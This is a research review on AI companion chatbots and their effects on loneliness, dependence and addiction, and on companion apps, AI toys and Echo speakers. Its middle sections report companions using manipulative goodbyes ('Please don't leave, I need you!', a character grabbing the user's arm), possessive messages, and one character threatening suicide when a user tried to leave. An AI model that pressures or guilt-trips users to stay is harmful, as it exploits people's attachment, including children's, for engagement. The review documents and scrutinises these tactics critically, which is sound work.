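The largest of these trials varied how much the chatbot behaved like a friend. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) gave 2,028 British adults one of five versions of the same language model. The versions ranged from one that was cold and formal to one that joked, expressed emotion and showed interest in the user. The researchers adjusted the model's warmth by strengthening or weakening a pattern in its internal activity. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, about either personal matters or politics.

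At first, people found the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the advantage had shrunk to 4 points. But people with a warmer version were on average about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and this sadness grew over the four weeks. They also became more interested in having an AI companion in future. Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting something more while liking it less, a pattern that also occurs in addiction.

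The warmer versions did not improve emotional or social health. People who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Everyone in the trial talked to a chatbot, so this comparison can't show whether personal conversations did harm or political ones did good. The researchers also compared both groups with 1,506 people who had just one conversation. Only the political group had better emotional health than these people, which suggests that personal conversations failed to help rather than did harm. However, people were not randomly assigned between the two studies.

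Attachment was strongest at a moderate level of warmth, because the warmest version put people off. That level was also the most engaging, so a company that adjusted its chatbot only to make it more engaging could end up with the version that creates the most attachment. The typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to that level of warmth.

### The amount of use

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions. Each condition combined a way of talking (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with a kind of conversation (personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever the person liked). The researchers set a minimum amount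 of use but did not assign anyone to use the chatbot heavily.

Across all nine conditions, people ended the month slightly less lonely but socialising slightly less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the time of year could explain both changes.

People who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier and socialised less. They also scored higher for problematic use and for emotional dependence, which here meant feeling a need for the chatbot and distress when separated from it. These associations remained after the researchers adjusted for people's starting scores, but they were small, and how lonely someone was at the start mattered far more.

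Participants were randomly assigned a way of talking to ChatGPT, but they chose how long to talk. They averaged 5.3 minutes a day, with individual averages ranging from 1 minute to about 28. A breakup in the second week might have led someone to talk to ChatGPT more and also left them lonelier at the end of the month. Adjusting for loneliness on the first day would not correct for that. To find out what heavy use does, researchers would have to assign some people to five minutes a day and others to an hour or more, which is hard to justify if they expect the longer use to cause harm.

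For a given amount of use, people who used voice ended up less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, although the advantage faded with longer use. But the expressive voice also led people to talk for longer, 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text. If longer use does harm, comparing people at equal amounts of use leaves out part of the voice's effect.

Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones did, but less dependent on ChatGPT. Among heavier users, non-personal conversations were associated with more dependence. As in the trial by Zhao and colleagues, an assistant's everyday usefulness may matter as much as its talk about feelings.

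Averages can also hide a small group of people who respond very differently. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used automated tools to analyse more than 3 million conversations and surveyed more than 4,000 users. A small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. OpenAI employees co-wrote both this paper and the one reporting the trial. This gave the researchers access to data that outsiders can't normally see, but the company has an interest in the results.

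### A year with Character.AI

None of these trials lasted longer than four weeks, so the evidence on longer use comes from surveys. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the app intensively at the start tended to use it more for companionship and confide in it more a year later. Users who were more engaged at the second survey had lower wellbeing, even after adjusting for their wellbeing at the first.

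Zhang and colleagues conclude that these users had lower wellbeing mainly because they spent less time with other people in person. But by their own estimates, reduced contact accounts for only about a quarter of the association between intensity of use and lower wellbeing. The rest was not statistically significant, but that doesn't mean it was zero.

It is also unclear what caused what, because the researchers measured time with other people only in the second survey, along with current chatbot use and wellbeing. Someone whose friends had moved away might have turned to Character.AI as a result. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants did not return for the second survey, mostly because they had left the recruitment website, and the most intensive users were less likely to come back. Of the 439 companion app users who returned, 108 (about a quarter) had stopped using chatbots within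 a year or so.

An observational study in *Nature Human Behaviour*, by some of the same researchers, found that people who confided most in their chatbots had the lowest wellbeing. The pattern was strongest among those with few people to talk to. The study could have found this even if confiding did no harm, because unhappy people with few friends have more to confide and fewer people to confide in. SmarterArticles' *Social Junk Food* (2026) nonetheless takes the pattern as evidence that confiding in a machine works "in the wrong direction".

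### Robots and speakers for older people

The strongest evidence for robots comes from dementia care, where the aim is usually to calm and engage people. *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia Symptoms* (Moyle et al., 2017) tested Paro, a furry robot seal that responds to touch and sound. The researchers randomly assigned 28 Australian care homes, with 415 residents, to usual care, Paro, or Paro with its robotic functions switched off. Residents given a seal spent 15 minutes with it three times a week for ten weeks.

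Residents given Paro, a robotic seal, showed more pleasure and less agitation on video than those who received usual care. Paro's only advantage over a switched-off version was that residents looked at it and talked to it more. A standard agitation questionnaire showed no difference between the three groups. Much of the benefit may therefore come from having something soft to hold.

The evidence on loneliness is mixed. De Freitas and colleagues cite reviews in which robot pets did not significantly reduce loneliness, and more promising studies of older adults. In one of these, a small randomised trial from 2008, visits from Sony's robot dog Aibo reduced loneliness among nursing-home residents about as much as visits from a real dog.

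In 2023, New York State's Office for the Aging announced a 95% reduction in loneliness among users of ElliQ, a talking tabletop robot that it gives to some older residents to use at home. The figure came from users' own reports. It may mean that 95% of them felt some improvement, since a 95% fall in average loneliness would be extraordinary. There was also no control group, and people who accept a robot when they are especially lonely may feel better a few months later even without one.

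*The groundbreaking new research revealing what drives loneliness* (Bennett, 2026) describes a similar study of Amazon's Echo at the University of Nebraska-Lincoln. Researchers gave an Echo to 34 people over 50 who lived alone and asked them to use it for at least half an hour a day. The participants greeted Alexa, played games with it and made video calls. Their loneliness fell slightly over three months, but everyone received an Echo, so there was no comparison group.

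The decrease was larger for people whose Echo had a screen. One participant's face "lit up" when he video-called his niece, who was driving a combine harvester. He benefited from seeing his niece. A speaker that connects people to their relatives may reduce loneliness even if talking to the speaker itself does not.

### Three types of chatbot addiction

Some people describe a reliance that is far more serious than anything in the trials. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, analysed 334 posts and comments on Reddit by people who said they had used chatbots addictively. The "AI Genie" is the researchers' name for what these accounts have in common, a chatbot that gives users exactly what they want for very little effort. They identified three types of addiction:

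- Escapist roleplay (125 cases) involves immersion in invented worlds and characters. Some of these users had long had a problem with excessive daydreaming, which the chatbot made more vivid.
- Pseudosocial companionship (86 cases) involves a strong attachment to a chatbot as a friend, partner or therapist. Users mentioned its constant agreement and praise, and a few liked knowing that they couldn't hurt it.
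- The epistemic rabbit hole (13 cases) involves compulsively pursuing questions and information.

Only the second type closely matches the usual picture of emotional reliance. The largest group seems to have been hooked on stories, which may call for different help. Of the 197 entries that mentioned symptoms, 55% described constant preoccupation with the chatbot, 32% conflict with work or other parts of life, and 23% failed attempts to cut down. One person kept deleting and reinstalling the app, and felt chest pain when doing anything else.

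These accounts show that some people feel unable to stop and believe their lives have suffered. They can't show how common this is, because the researchers searched for discussions of addiction and analysed only those in which people said they were addicted. Nobody examined these people or checked whether depression or another condition had come first. The third type is based on very few cases. Other researchers dispute whether chatbot addiction is a useful diagnosis, because there is little evidence that it impairs people's lives the way established addictions do.

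Relief and dependence can also occur in the same person. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes a study by Liu and colleagues in which one group of companion-chatbot users, the "satisfied dependents", were less lonely but showed more problematic use. Taking the chatbot away could both help and harm them. Other research has found that users who depended on Replika felt intense loss when the company changed it.

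### Who is most at risk, and how many people are affected

Fang and colleagues found that people who tend to become strongly attached to others, or who avoid their own emotions, ended the month lonelier. People who had used companion apps before, or who trusted ChatGPT more, became more dependent on it. These findings come from exploratory analyses of many characteristics, some of which will look important by chance. The researchers measured trust only at the end, when dependence may already have increased it.

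Teenagers may be at greater risk, but these trials tested only adults and university students. Zhang and colleagues cite a national survey in which roughly three-quarters of American teenagers had used an AI companion and more than half used one at least a few times a month. Participants in the trial by Fang and colleagues were 40 years old on average, so its results may not apply well to 14-year-olds.

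Estimates of how many people rely heavily on chatbots depend greatly on the definition. Before their trial, Kirk and colleagues asked their participants, a representative sample of the British population, how they had used AI over the past year. A third had used it for companionship, social interaction or emotional support; 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Most of them used general assistants such as ChatGPT. Daily use for comfort is some indication of reliance but can also be harmless.

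OpenAI used a much narrower definition in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). It estimated that about 0.15% of people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. If that rate still held in December 2026, about 1.8 million of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users would have shown these signs. OpenAI based the estimate on its own analysis of conversations, so it would miss people who are attached but don't show it in what they type.

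Kirk and colleagues also report that 23% of people in their trial showed signs of forming a dependency, meaning they grew sadder about conversations ending while liking the chatbot less. This is far from a diagnosis, and the figure includes people who talked to colder versions, so comparing the versions is more informative. For every 23 people who talked to a warmer version rather than a colder one, about one more person showed the pattern. When the conversations were also personal, there was about one more for every 11 people.

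### Products that earn money from advertising or shopping

Only one of the six chatbot trials involved a service that carried advertising. ChatGPT was already showing ads to some Americans when Zhao and colleagues began their trial in May 2026. But they studied what happened when people stopped using AI assistants that they had used mostly for work, and did not compare people who saw ads with people who didn't.

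Fang and colleagues tested ChatGPT before it had ads. De Freitas and colleagues built their own chatbots, as did Li, and none of these chatbots sold anything. Kirk and colleagues modified a freely available model from Meta, but participants used it in a research setting, separate from Meta's advertising business. Replika was the only commercial companion app in the six trials, and the ads it showed users were for its own subscription.

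The Echo was the only retailer's product in these studies, and the evidence on it was the weakest, coming from 34 people with no control group. None of the studies compared a companion funded by subscriptions with the same companion funded by advertising or sales.

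## Tactics that keep users from leaving

Some companion products make it harder to stop using them. They answer a goodbye with a plea or a teaser, reward daily use, and leave people unsure how to cancel. Researchers have found such tactics in popular apps and in toys for young children. In experiments, the replies to goodbyes kept people in the conversation for up to 82 seconds longer on average, but those people had used the companion for 15 minutes at most.

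Such a tactic is a dark pattern if it benefits the company at the user's expense, whether or not anyone intended it to. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) takes this definition from a 2021 paper by Mathur, Kshirsagar and Mayer.

Online shops used dark patterns long before chatbots did, and in 2019 Mathur and colleagues searched about 11,000 shopping websites for them. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) gives the example of a customer who can turn down an offer only by clicking "No, I like paying full price", which designers call confirmshaming. Other online services let people delete an account only from a desktop computer, or make them confirm the request by email. These patterns work through embarrassment and inconvenience, but a companion product can also use the person's feelings for it.

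### How six apps respond to a goodbye

People often say goodbye to a chatbot before they close it, which gives the app a chance to persuade them to stay. De Freitas and colleagues searched three sets of conversations for common farewells. Farewells appeared in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of conversations with two newer companions. Longer conversations were more likely to contain one.

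The researchers then tested six companion apps 200 times each. In each test, OpenAI's language model GPT-4o played the user for four messages, and then the researchers sent a goodbye chosen at random from a list, such as "I think I'll log off now." Two of the researchers judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative, and they nearly always agreed.

| App | Manipulative replies out of 200 | Share | Showed ads | Sold premium features |
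| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PolyBuzz | 118 | 59% | Yes | Yes |
| Talkie | 114 | 57% | Yes | Yes |
| Replika | 62 | 31% | No | Yes |
| Character.ai | 53 | 26.5% | No | Yes |
| Chai | 27 | 13.5% | Yes | Yes |
| Flourish | 0 | 0% | No | No |

The manipulative replies fall into six categories of tactic. Their shares add up to more than 100%, apparently because some replies used more than one.

- Leaving too soon (34%): the reply suggests that the user is going early, as in "You're leaving already?"
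- Emotional neglect (21%): the reply implies that the character will suffer, as in "Please don't leave, I need you!"
- Pressure to respond (20%): the reply presses the user with questions that seem to demand an answer.
- Curiosity hook (16%): the reply hints at something the user will miss, as in "before you go, I want to say one more thing." The researchers call this fear of missing out.
- Restraint (13%): the character refuses to let the user go, for instance by grabbing the user's arm in the story.
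- Ignoring the goodbye (3%): the conversation carries on as if the user had not mentioned leaving.

The paper's average of 37% excludes Flourish, a wellness app. Including it lowers the average to 31%. Neither figure measures how often a typical user encounters these tactics, because each app counts equally regardless of how many people use it.

The conversations were also unusual because no real user was leaving, although the paper's summary refers to "real farewells". GPT-4o was instructed to keep asking follow-up questions, and then the simulated user left after four messages. A friend might also say "already?" to someone who left so abruptly, so longer conversations might produce fewer complaints about leaving too soon. The abrupt exit does little to excuse the pleas and the arm-grabbing, which came from characters that had barely met the user.

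These five apps provide little evidence about whether advertising explains the differences in manipulation, because one app changes the result so much. The three apps with ads gave manipulative replies 43% of the time, compared with 29% for Replika and Character.ai, which had no ads. But Chai, which showed ads, had the lowest rate of the five, and without it the average for apps with ads would be 58%. Both kinds of app have a financial reason to keep users. Apps with ads earn more the longer people stay, while Replika and Character.ai sell subscriptions, so they gain when users stay attached enough to renew.

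The choice of characters may matter as much as the funding. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers chose popular characters from those shown on the screen, and popular characters may be clingy. On Replika, they created a new profile for each conversation.

Flourish gave no manipulative replies in 200 attempts, so its true rate in conversations like these is probably below 1.5%. This shows that a companion app can let users leave without manipulating them. Flourish had no ads or premium features at the time, it aims to improve users' wellbeing, and its maker is a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose as well as a duty to its shareholders. The test can't show which of these differences from the other apps matter.

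### Curiosity, anger and politeness

De Freitas and colleagues also tested in an experiment whether such replies keep people talking. They paid 1,161 adults $3 each to chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion they had built on OpenAI's GPT-4, and then told everyone to say goodbye. They randomly assigned each person to receive either a neutral reply or one that used one of five tactics (they did not test ignoring the goodbye). People could then leave at once or chat for up to ten more minutes.

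The last column of the table comes from a separate survey of 1,137 people, who read a short exchange with a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to quit (0–100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Curiosity hook | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
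| Pressure to respond | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

All five tactics kept people longer than the neutral reply did. The paper reports up to 14 times more engagement, a ratio that is so large because hardly anyone wrote anything after the neutral reply. The curiosity hook added about three and a half short messages and 82 seconds. Someone who said goodbye once a day and responded to the hook every time would spend 41 extra minutes a month in the app, though people would probably learn to ignore a hook that never led to anything.

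These participants also had no reason of their own to leave, since the researchers chose the moment, and some may have thought that answering Jessie was part of the job. This applied equally to all six groups, so the differences between the replies are still good evidence that wording matters. Someone who needs to leave may stay for a quite different number of seconds.

After the chat, participants rated how they had felt when reading Jessie's reply. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after the curiosity hook. Anger helped explain why they wrote more after every tactic, but not why they stayed longer, which fits with short, irritated replies. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained the effect.

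People gave these ratings after they finished, so the ratings alone are weak evidence of cause and effect. A further experiment with 1,160 people gives better evidence. The curiosity hook raised their curiosity by 15 to 18 points on a 100-point scale but hardly changed their enjoyment. They stayed because they wanted to know what was coming, but they did not expect to enjoy it more than people who received a neutral goodbye did.

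Politeness may matter more than the paper's emphasis on curiosity and anger suggests. The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which people had sent at least one more message. In 75% of them the person repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% the person was courteous about it. Even after the restraint message, one participant offered to talk again "after 8:00 pm EST". Others were less polite, and one wrote, "you're going to stop existing lol". Nass and his colleagues saw similar courtesy in the 1990s, when students were polite to a desktop computer. But the researchers did not ask people whether they felt obliged to be polite, so it is unknown how much of the extra time politeness explains.

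The further experiment also compared people who had talked to Jessie for 5 minutes with people who had talked for 15. The curiosity hook, which works much like a television cliffhanger, worked equally well on both groups, so it doesn't seem to depend on a bond with Jessie.

These experiments didn't test how attachment changes the effect of such tactics. A fifteen-minute chat is too short to form a relationship, and the researchers varied the length of the chat only for the curiosity hook. A plea such as "I need you" should have more effect on someone who has confided in the same character for a year. Kirk and colleagues found that people with warmer chatbots grew sadder when conversations ended, and Rauh and colleagues reasonably suggest that manipulative goodbyes may therefore have considerable influence on such users.

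### What the tactics cost the company

Companies that pressure users to stay may lose them. In the survey, restraint raised intention to quit by 28 points compared with a neutral reply, and emotional neglect raised it by 24. People also said they would be more likely to warn others about the app. Their agreement that the company deserved to be sued rose from 17 out of 100 to 37 for restraint and 31 for emotional neglect.

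The curiosity hook was the most effective of the five tactics and also did the least harm to the company. People's intention to quit, desire to warn others and views on lawsuits were all about the same as after a neutral reply. They rated the hook as more manipulative but didn't hold it against the company.

A company worried about its reputation would therefore have good reason to remove the replies that sound abusive, but little reason to remove the teasers. This conclusion depends on people's reactions to a few lines from an app they had never used. Even after a neutral goodbye, their average intention to quit was 46 out of 100, so many of them can't have been keen on the app. Someone fond of a companion might forgive much more, or feel more betrayed.

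### Relationship-based deceptive patterns

People who have used a companion for months describe a wider range of tactics. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion. Thirteen also used a diary to share excerpts from their chats.

From these accounts, the researchers define relationship-based deceptive patterns as designs that exploit people's impulse to build and look after relationships to get them to act in the product's interest instead of their own. An early example is confirmshaming, which presents a refusal as letting someone down. Another is a cartoon character in a children's app that urges the child to tap something. The dating company Match used a related tactic when it sent people notices that someone liked them, to bring them back to the site or sell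 them a subscription.

Many of the companions asked users for care. One woman's companion asked every morning whether she really loved it, and kept asking after she swore she did. When a man told his companion that he was tired of studying, it replied that it was worried he would stop talking to it once his life improved, and he began to comfort it. While another woman was visiting her boyfriend, she received notifications asking where she was and why she was with someone else.

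In the most extreme case, a participant tried to end her relationship with a Character.AI character because it was possessive, and the character threatened suicide. She knew it wasn't a real person, but the threat frightened her, and she is now afraid to try another AI relationship.

One participant linked these dramas to money. When she argued with her companion, it would block her, and she had to win it back. The arguments quickly used up her free daily messages, and then she had to pay. This is the clearest example in the study of attachment turning into income. But a daily limit affects any long conversation, and her account can't show whether the company planned the arguments.

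Some of the behaviour is harder to judge. A companion told one participant that it might be good for her to go out and meet people, then added, "you always have me". Chen and Hiniker treat such assurances as a way of fostering dependence, but a good friend might say the same thing. They also object to companions ending nearly every turn with a follow-up question. A single question shows interest, but asking one after every message leaves the conversation no natural place to stop.

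The researchers conclude that AI companions "are designed to hold onto their users", but they studied users' experiences and did not interview developers or examine how the products work. The sample was small, a few participants had already written publicly about their relationships, and every participant chose which excerpts to share. The study is good evidence that these tactics occur, but it can't show how often.

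### Rewards, pop-ups and cancellation

Much of what keeps people in an app is outside the conversation. Rauh and colleagues examined Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi in November 2025. One researcher followed a script to sign up for each app, explore the free version, buy a subscription and cancel it. Others studied recordings of these sessions and marked every dark pattern they saw.

They counted 276 across the five apps, from 50 in Nomi to 63 in Replika. Of these, 87 involved missing, unclear or misleading information, such as a claim that a character had "infinite" memory. Another 100 involved the way the app presented choices. Just over half of these made one option more prominent, typically with a large button to subscribe and a tiny "X" to decline. The remaining 89 included many pop-up ads, such as the full-screen video ad that HiWaifu plays every time the user opens a chat.

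Several features give people a reason to return:

- Replika, Linky and Paradot give virtual money to users who open the app each day. Leftover virtual money is a further reason to come back, because it has no use anywhere else.
- The same three apps assign a level to the user's relationship with a character. Higher levels unlock features such as greater intimacy.
- Linky sends dozens of notifications a day, most of them sexually suggestive. To turn them off, the user has to find at least four settings on two screens.

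Linky, Replika, Paradot and HiWaifu also made leaving harder than it should be by not explaining clearly how to cancel a subscription. When the researchers told each character that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app, Nomi's character said "Wait, please don't go!" and that it would miss the user deeply. Linky and Replika asked why. HiWaifu described the character walking away, and Paradot sent a picture of the character with a blank expression. These were single replies, so another attempt might have gone differently.

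The audit is more useful as a catalogue of methods than as a measure of harm. Its total of 276 dark patterns has no baseline, because the researchers did not examine fitness apps or mobile games in the same way, and many of those also have daily rewards and large subscribe buttons. The total counts a small "X" the same as a misleading claim about what a subscription includes, and an app with more screens has more places for dark patterns to appear. The researchers also disagreed about 23 of the 276, often over whether a feature was manipulative or ordinary marketing.

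Companion apps are distinctive because they combine these methods with a relationship. Mobile games also have levels, but Paradot's points measure the user's closeness to a companion they may love. Replika's subscription screen shows the user's own companion in the background.

### Toys that object when a child leaves

Similar replies turn up in children's toys. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), a report for the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund, describes tests of four AI toys. One could not stay connected to the internet. The others were Miko 3, a small wheeled robot with a face on its screen; Grok, a plush rocket from Curio, unrelated to the chatbot of the same name; and Kumma, a teddy bear from FoloToy.

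Miko 3 and Grok sometimes discouraged the testers from leaving. When a tester asked Miko 3, "Can I go now?", it displayed a frightened face, moved its body as if shaking its head and suggested another activity. Grok once answered "Oh, no. Bummer" and proposed doing something fun together, but at other times it wished the tester a great time. Kumma said that leaving was fine and that it would be there whenever the tester wanted to talk.

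When a tester told the Miko 3 robot, "I want to play with my friends," it began playing a nursery rhyme video. Murray and colleagues could not tell whether the robot's maker had intended the video to keep children there. A malfunction seems at least as likely. In a later test by the nonprofit Common Sense Media, the same model took "Sits down next to you" as a reference to a pop song, and it played "Mary Had a Little Lamb" when the tester named an Eminem song as a favourite. Whether or not it is intended, a video can distract a child who was about to go and find some friends.

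Other features of Miko 3 must be deliberate. It gives children virtual gems for every day they play with it, and they can trade the gems for stickers. After each exchange, it displays four suggestions for what to do next. Even if the family has no subscription, the last suggestion is sometimes an activity that requires one, at $14.99 a month. A child who taps it and gets nothing may well ask a parent to pay.

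Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) covers Miko 3 and two plush toys, Grem and Bondu. When a tester using an account for a six-year-old ignored Bondu, it sent several messages to restart the conversation. When a tester expressed worry about using it too much, it replied, "I'm real as your friend". In a national poll by Common Sense Media, 22% of parents wanted an AI toy to be a companion for their child and 56% specifically did not.

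Some of the toys limit free use to 30 hours a month. Common Sense Media criticises this because the toys present themselves as always available. The limit works out to about an hour a day, which could be good for a child if the toy simply said goodnight. It becomes a sales tactic when the child has to ask a parent to pay before a toy they see as a best friend will talk again.

Senator Marsha Blackburn brought a Miko to a US Senate hearing in January 2026. According to Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026), she objected to phrases such as "please don't go!" and "take me with you".

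Both groups campaign on children's behalf, so they chose striking examples for their reports. Adults did the testing, the toys' answers varied between attempts, and neither group reported how often a toy objected when someone tried to leave. The reports show that toys on sale can respond this way. Whether children stay longer as a result is unknown, though a four-year-old who believes the toy has feelings would presumably find it harder to walk away than an adult would.

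### Designed or learned in training

Someone had to program the gems, relationship levels and notifications, so those features are deliberate, whatever their makers hoped to achieve. But De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether clingy goodbyes come from developers' instructions or from training, and whether the designers know how common they are.

A developer could instruct the model to keep the conversation going. A model could also produce these replies without being told to, because its training text includes many scenes in which one lover begs another to stay, and it may draw on them when it plays a devoted partner. A company could also train its model by rewarding replies that lead to longer conversations, which would favour the curiosity hook even if nobody at the company had thought of it.

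Users write some of the characters. Another user created the one that threatened suicide, basing it on a character in a book who had a mental illness. Linky has a category for possessive and obsessive characters. A user may have written a character's possessiveness, but the company decided to offer that character to other people.

The mix of tactics suggests that companies had not carefully tuned these replies for profit. If they had, they would probably have relied on the curiosity hook, which kept people longest and put nobody off. But the hook was less common than emotional neglect, which gained the fewest messages and made many people want to quit. This evidence is indirect, and the experiments involved strangers. A company might have found that pleading works better on users who are already attached.

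Six of the 16 people in Chen and Hiniker's study had their relationships with general assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek. The companion that expressed worry about being forgotten was ChatGPT, which OpenAI does not sell as a romantic partner. This is consistent with models learning such behaviour in training, though the user's instructions may have encouraged it.

Outsiders could partly separate these explanations by testing the underlying models directly. DarkBench, published by Kran and colleagues in 2025, tests prominent language models for dark patterns in the text they produce. Researchers could send the same 200 goodbyes to a companion app and to the model it runs on. If the app's replies pleaded with people to stay and the model's did not, the app's maker must have added something, such as an instruction, a character description or further training.

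The definition of a dark pattern doesn't depend on whether a developer wrote the app's plea to stay or the model learned it. A person who stays up late to comfort the app loses the same sleep either way. Outsiders can read the app's replies but usually can't see its instructions or training data. If the definition required intent, a company could also avoid the label by deliberately not checking how its product replies to users.

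The definition requires that the tactic leave the user worse off, and not every reply in these studies clearly does. "You're leaving already?" may take up a few seconds, and some people may find it charming. The best evidence that users were worse off is that they stayed longer without enjoying the conversation more, and that most of those who kept writing were still trying to leave. Delaying a single goodbye does little harm, but the harm would be much greater for someone who put off ending a relationship that was making them unhappy.

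Intent still matters for deciding whom to blame, and where the behaviour came from affects how hard it is to fix. A developer can delete an instruction in minutes, but behaviour learned in training may need further training, or a filter that checks each reply to a goodbye before the user sees it.

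## What companion products record and where the data go

A companion that remembers its user has to keep some record of what they say. Amazon's Echo is the best-documented example because Amazon publishes its settings, researchers have tested the device, and a lawsuit has made some internal figures public.

### From a spoken request to an advertisement

When someone says, "Alexa, add paper towels to my shopping list," the Echo's microphones are already on. The device holds a moment of recent sound in a temporary buffer and keeps comparing it with the wake word, here "Alexa." According to Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*, the device stores and sends nothing until it detects that word or someone presses a button. Another button cuts power to the microphones and turns on a red light, but the Echo then can't hear requests.

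When the Echo detects "Alexa", it turns on a blue light and starts sending audio to Amazon, including a fraction of a second from before the wake word. Owners can also set it to play a tone. Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs* explains that the company's servers check for the wake word again and end the stream if they don't find it.

Owners can no longer make a spoken request without this upload. Until March 28, 2025, a setting called "Do Not Send Voice Recordings" let some Echos process speech themselves. It worked only on three models, in the United States and in English, and SecurityWeek reported that fewer than 0.03% of customers used it. Amazon said in an email quoted by Gizmodo that its new AI features "rely on the processing power of Amazon's secure cloud". The Independent notes that processing on the device has improved but is still less accurate than processing in the cloud. This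 is a good reason for Alexa+ to use the cloud, but a weaker reason to upload a request to set a timer, which those three models could already interpret.

Amazon moved users of the earlier setting to "Don't save recordings". Their audio now goes to Amazon, which deletes it after processing the request.

Amazon's servers turn the request into text and add paper towels to the list. Owners can play the recording, read the transcript and delete both in the Alexa app, or have Amazon delete them automatically after 3 or 18 months. If they choose not to save recordings, Amazon still keeps transcripts for 30 days after the last request in a conversation. Even after a transcript is deleted, Amazon may keep records of what Alexa did and which products the person searched for, and it may go on using models it trained on the request.

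People also review what Amazon calls "an extremely small sample" of interactions to correct mistakes, such as when Alexa mistakes a request about Austin for one about Boston. Amazon doesn't say how many interactions people review. Owners can restrict the use of their voice recordings for improving the service.

The request may then affect which ads the owner gets. Amazon gives the example of a customer who orders paper towels and later sees or hears ads for cleaning products. Owners can turn off interest-based ads on Alexa, but they will still get other ads and personalised recommendations. The setting doesn't cover Amazon Music or Fire TV, even when someone controls them through Alexa.

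Other companies make apps for Alexa, called skills. Amazon doesn't give these companies voice recordings, but it may give them the text of a request and an advertising identifier, a code that lets a company recognise the same customer. Each company gets a different code for each device, and the owner can reset the codes. Owners can also tell the companies not to use the codes for targeted ads, but Amazon relies on the companies to comply.

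### What Alexa+ needs

Alexa+ relies on Amazon's servers and can draw on earlier conversations, notes, calendars, emails, attachments and linked accounts, as well as the latest request. If a user asks a music skill for a holiday playlist, Amazon may tell the skill's developer that the user previously discussed snorkelling gear and beaches.

When a customer joins Alexa+, Amazon turns on Follow Up Mode on compatible devices so people can continue a conversation without repeating the wake word. A light shows when the device is recording. According to Amazon's *Ask Alexa to Delete Your Voice History*, Alexa+ customers can't delete their history by voice and have to use the settings instead.

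Some of these features also make Alexa+ a better companion, because people don't have to say its name before every sentence and it can draw on earlier conversations. But the same features give Amazon more data. People provide that data by talking, but have to open a menu to erase it.

### How often an Echo records by mistake

A false wake is a recording that starts because the speaker mistook another sound for its wake word. The US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Granting in Part Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), from a lawsuit over Alexa recordings, gives figures for how often this happens. Each device decides about 2.4 million times a month whether it has heard the wake word, or nearly once a second. About one decision in a million results in a false wake:

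2,400,000 decisions × 1/1,000,000 = 2.4 false wakes per device per month

This fits the plaintiffs' evidence of one to three false wakes a month. The error rate is one in a million decisions, but nearly all of those decisions concern sounds that the device correctly ignores. The court also put false wakes at about one in every 100 recordings. Amazon declined to call false wakes "very rare" in public because most people will eventually experience one.

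A million devices would produce about 2.4 million false wakes a month, or 80,000 a day. *Tracking, Profiling, and Ad Targeting in the Alexa Echo Smart Speaker Ecosystem* (Iqbal, Nikkhah Bahrami and colleagues, 2023) cites an older figure of 46 million Echo devices in the United States, which would produce about 110 million false wakes a month. That is hard to reconcile with the plaintiffs' estimate of hundreds of millions of false wakes since Alexa's launch, because 46 million devices would reach that total within months. Many devices may be unplugged, or the figures may count different things, so the rate per device is more dependable than any national total.

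Homes also differ widely from the average. The court noted that a household that includes someone called Alexa, or owns a Lexus, might have false wakes every day. Owners can find these recordings in their history and delete them. The figures don't show how long the recordings last or how many contain private conversation.

### The Echo audit

Amazon's systems are closed to outsiders, so Iqbal and colleagues looked for signs of what happened to the data after it left the speaker. They set up ten Echos, each with its own Amazon account. On each of nine, they installed 50 popular skills from a single category, such as fashion or dating, and used a synthetic voice to speak sample commands. The tenth was a control, with no skills and no commands.

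The researchers used a router to record where each Echo sent data. The traffic was encrypted, so they could see its destination but not its contents. Of the 450 skills, 446 contacted Amazon and 31 contacted other companies, some of which specialise in audio advertising and tracking.

They then visited the same popular websites at the same time in browsers logged in to each Amazon account. Many websites auction their advertising space as the page loads, and advertisers tend to bid more when they know something about the visitor. Higher bids for the fashion account than for the control would therefore suggest that advertisers had learned something from the fashion account's Echo activity. The table compares each account's bids with the control's.

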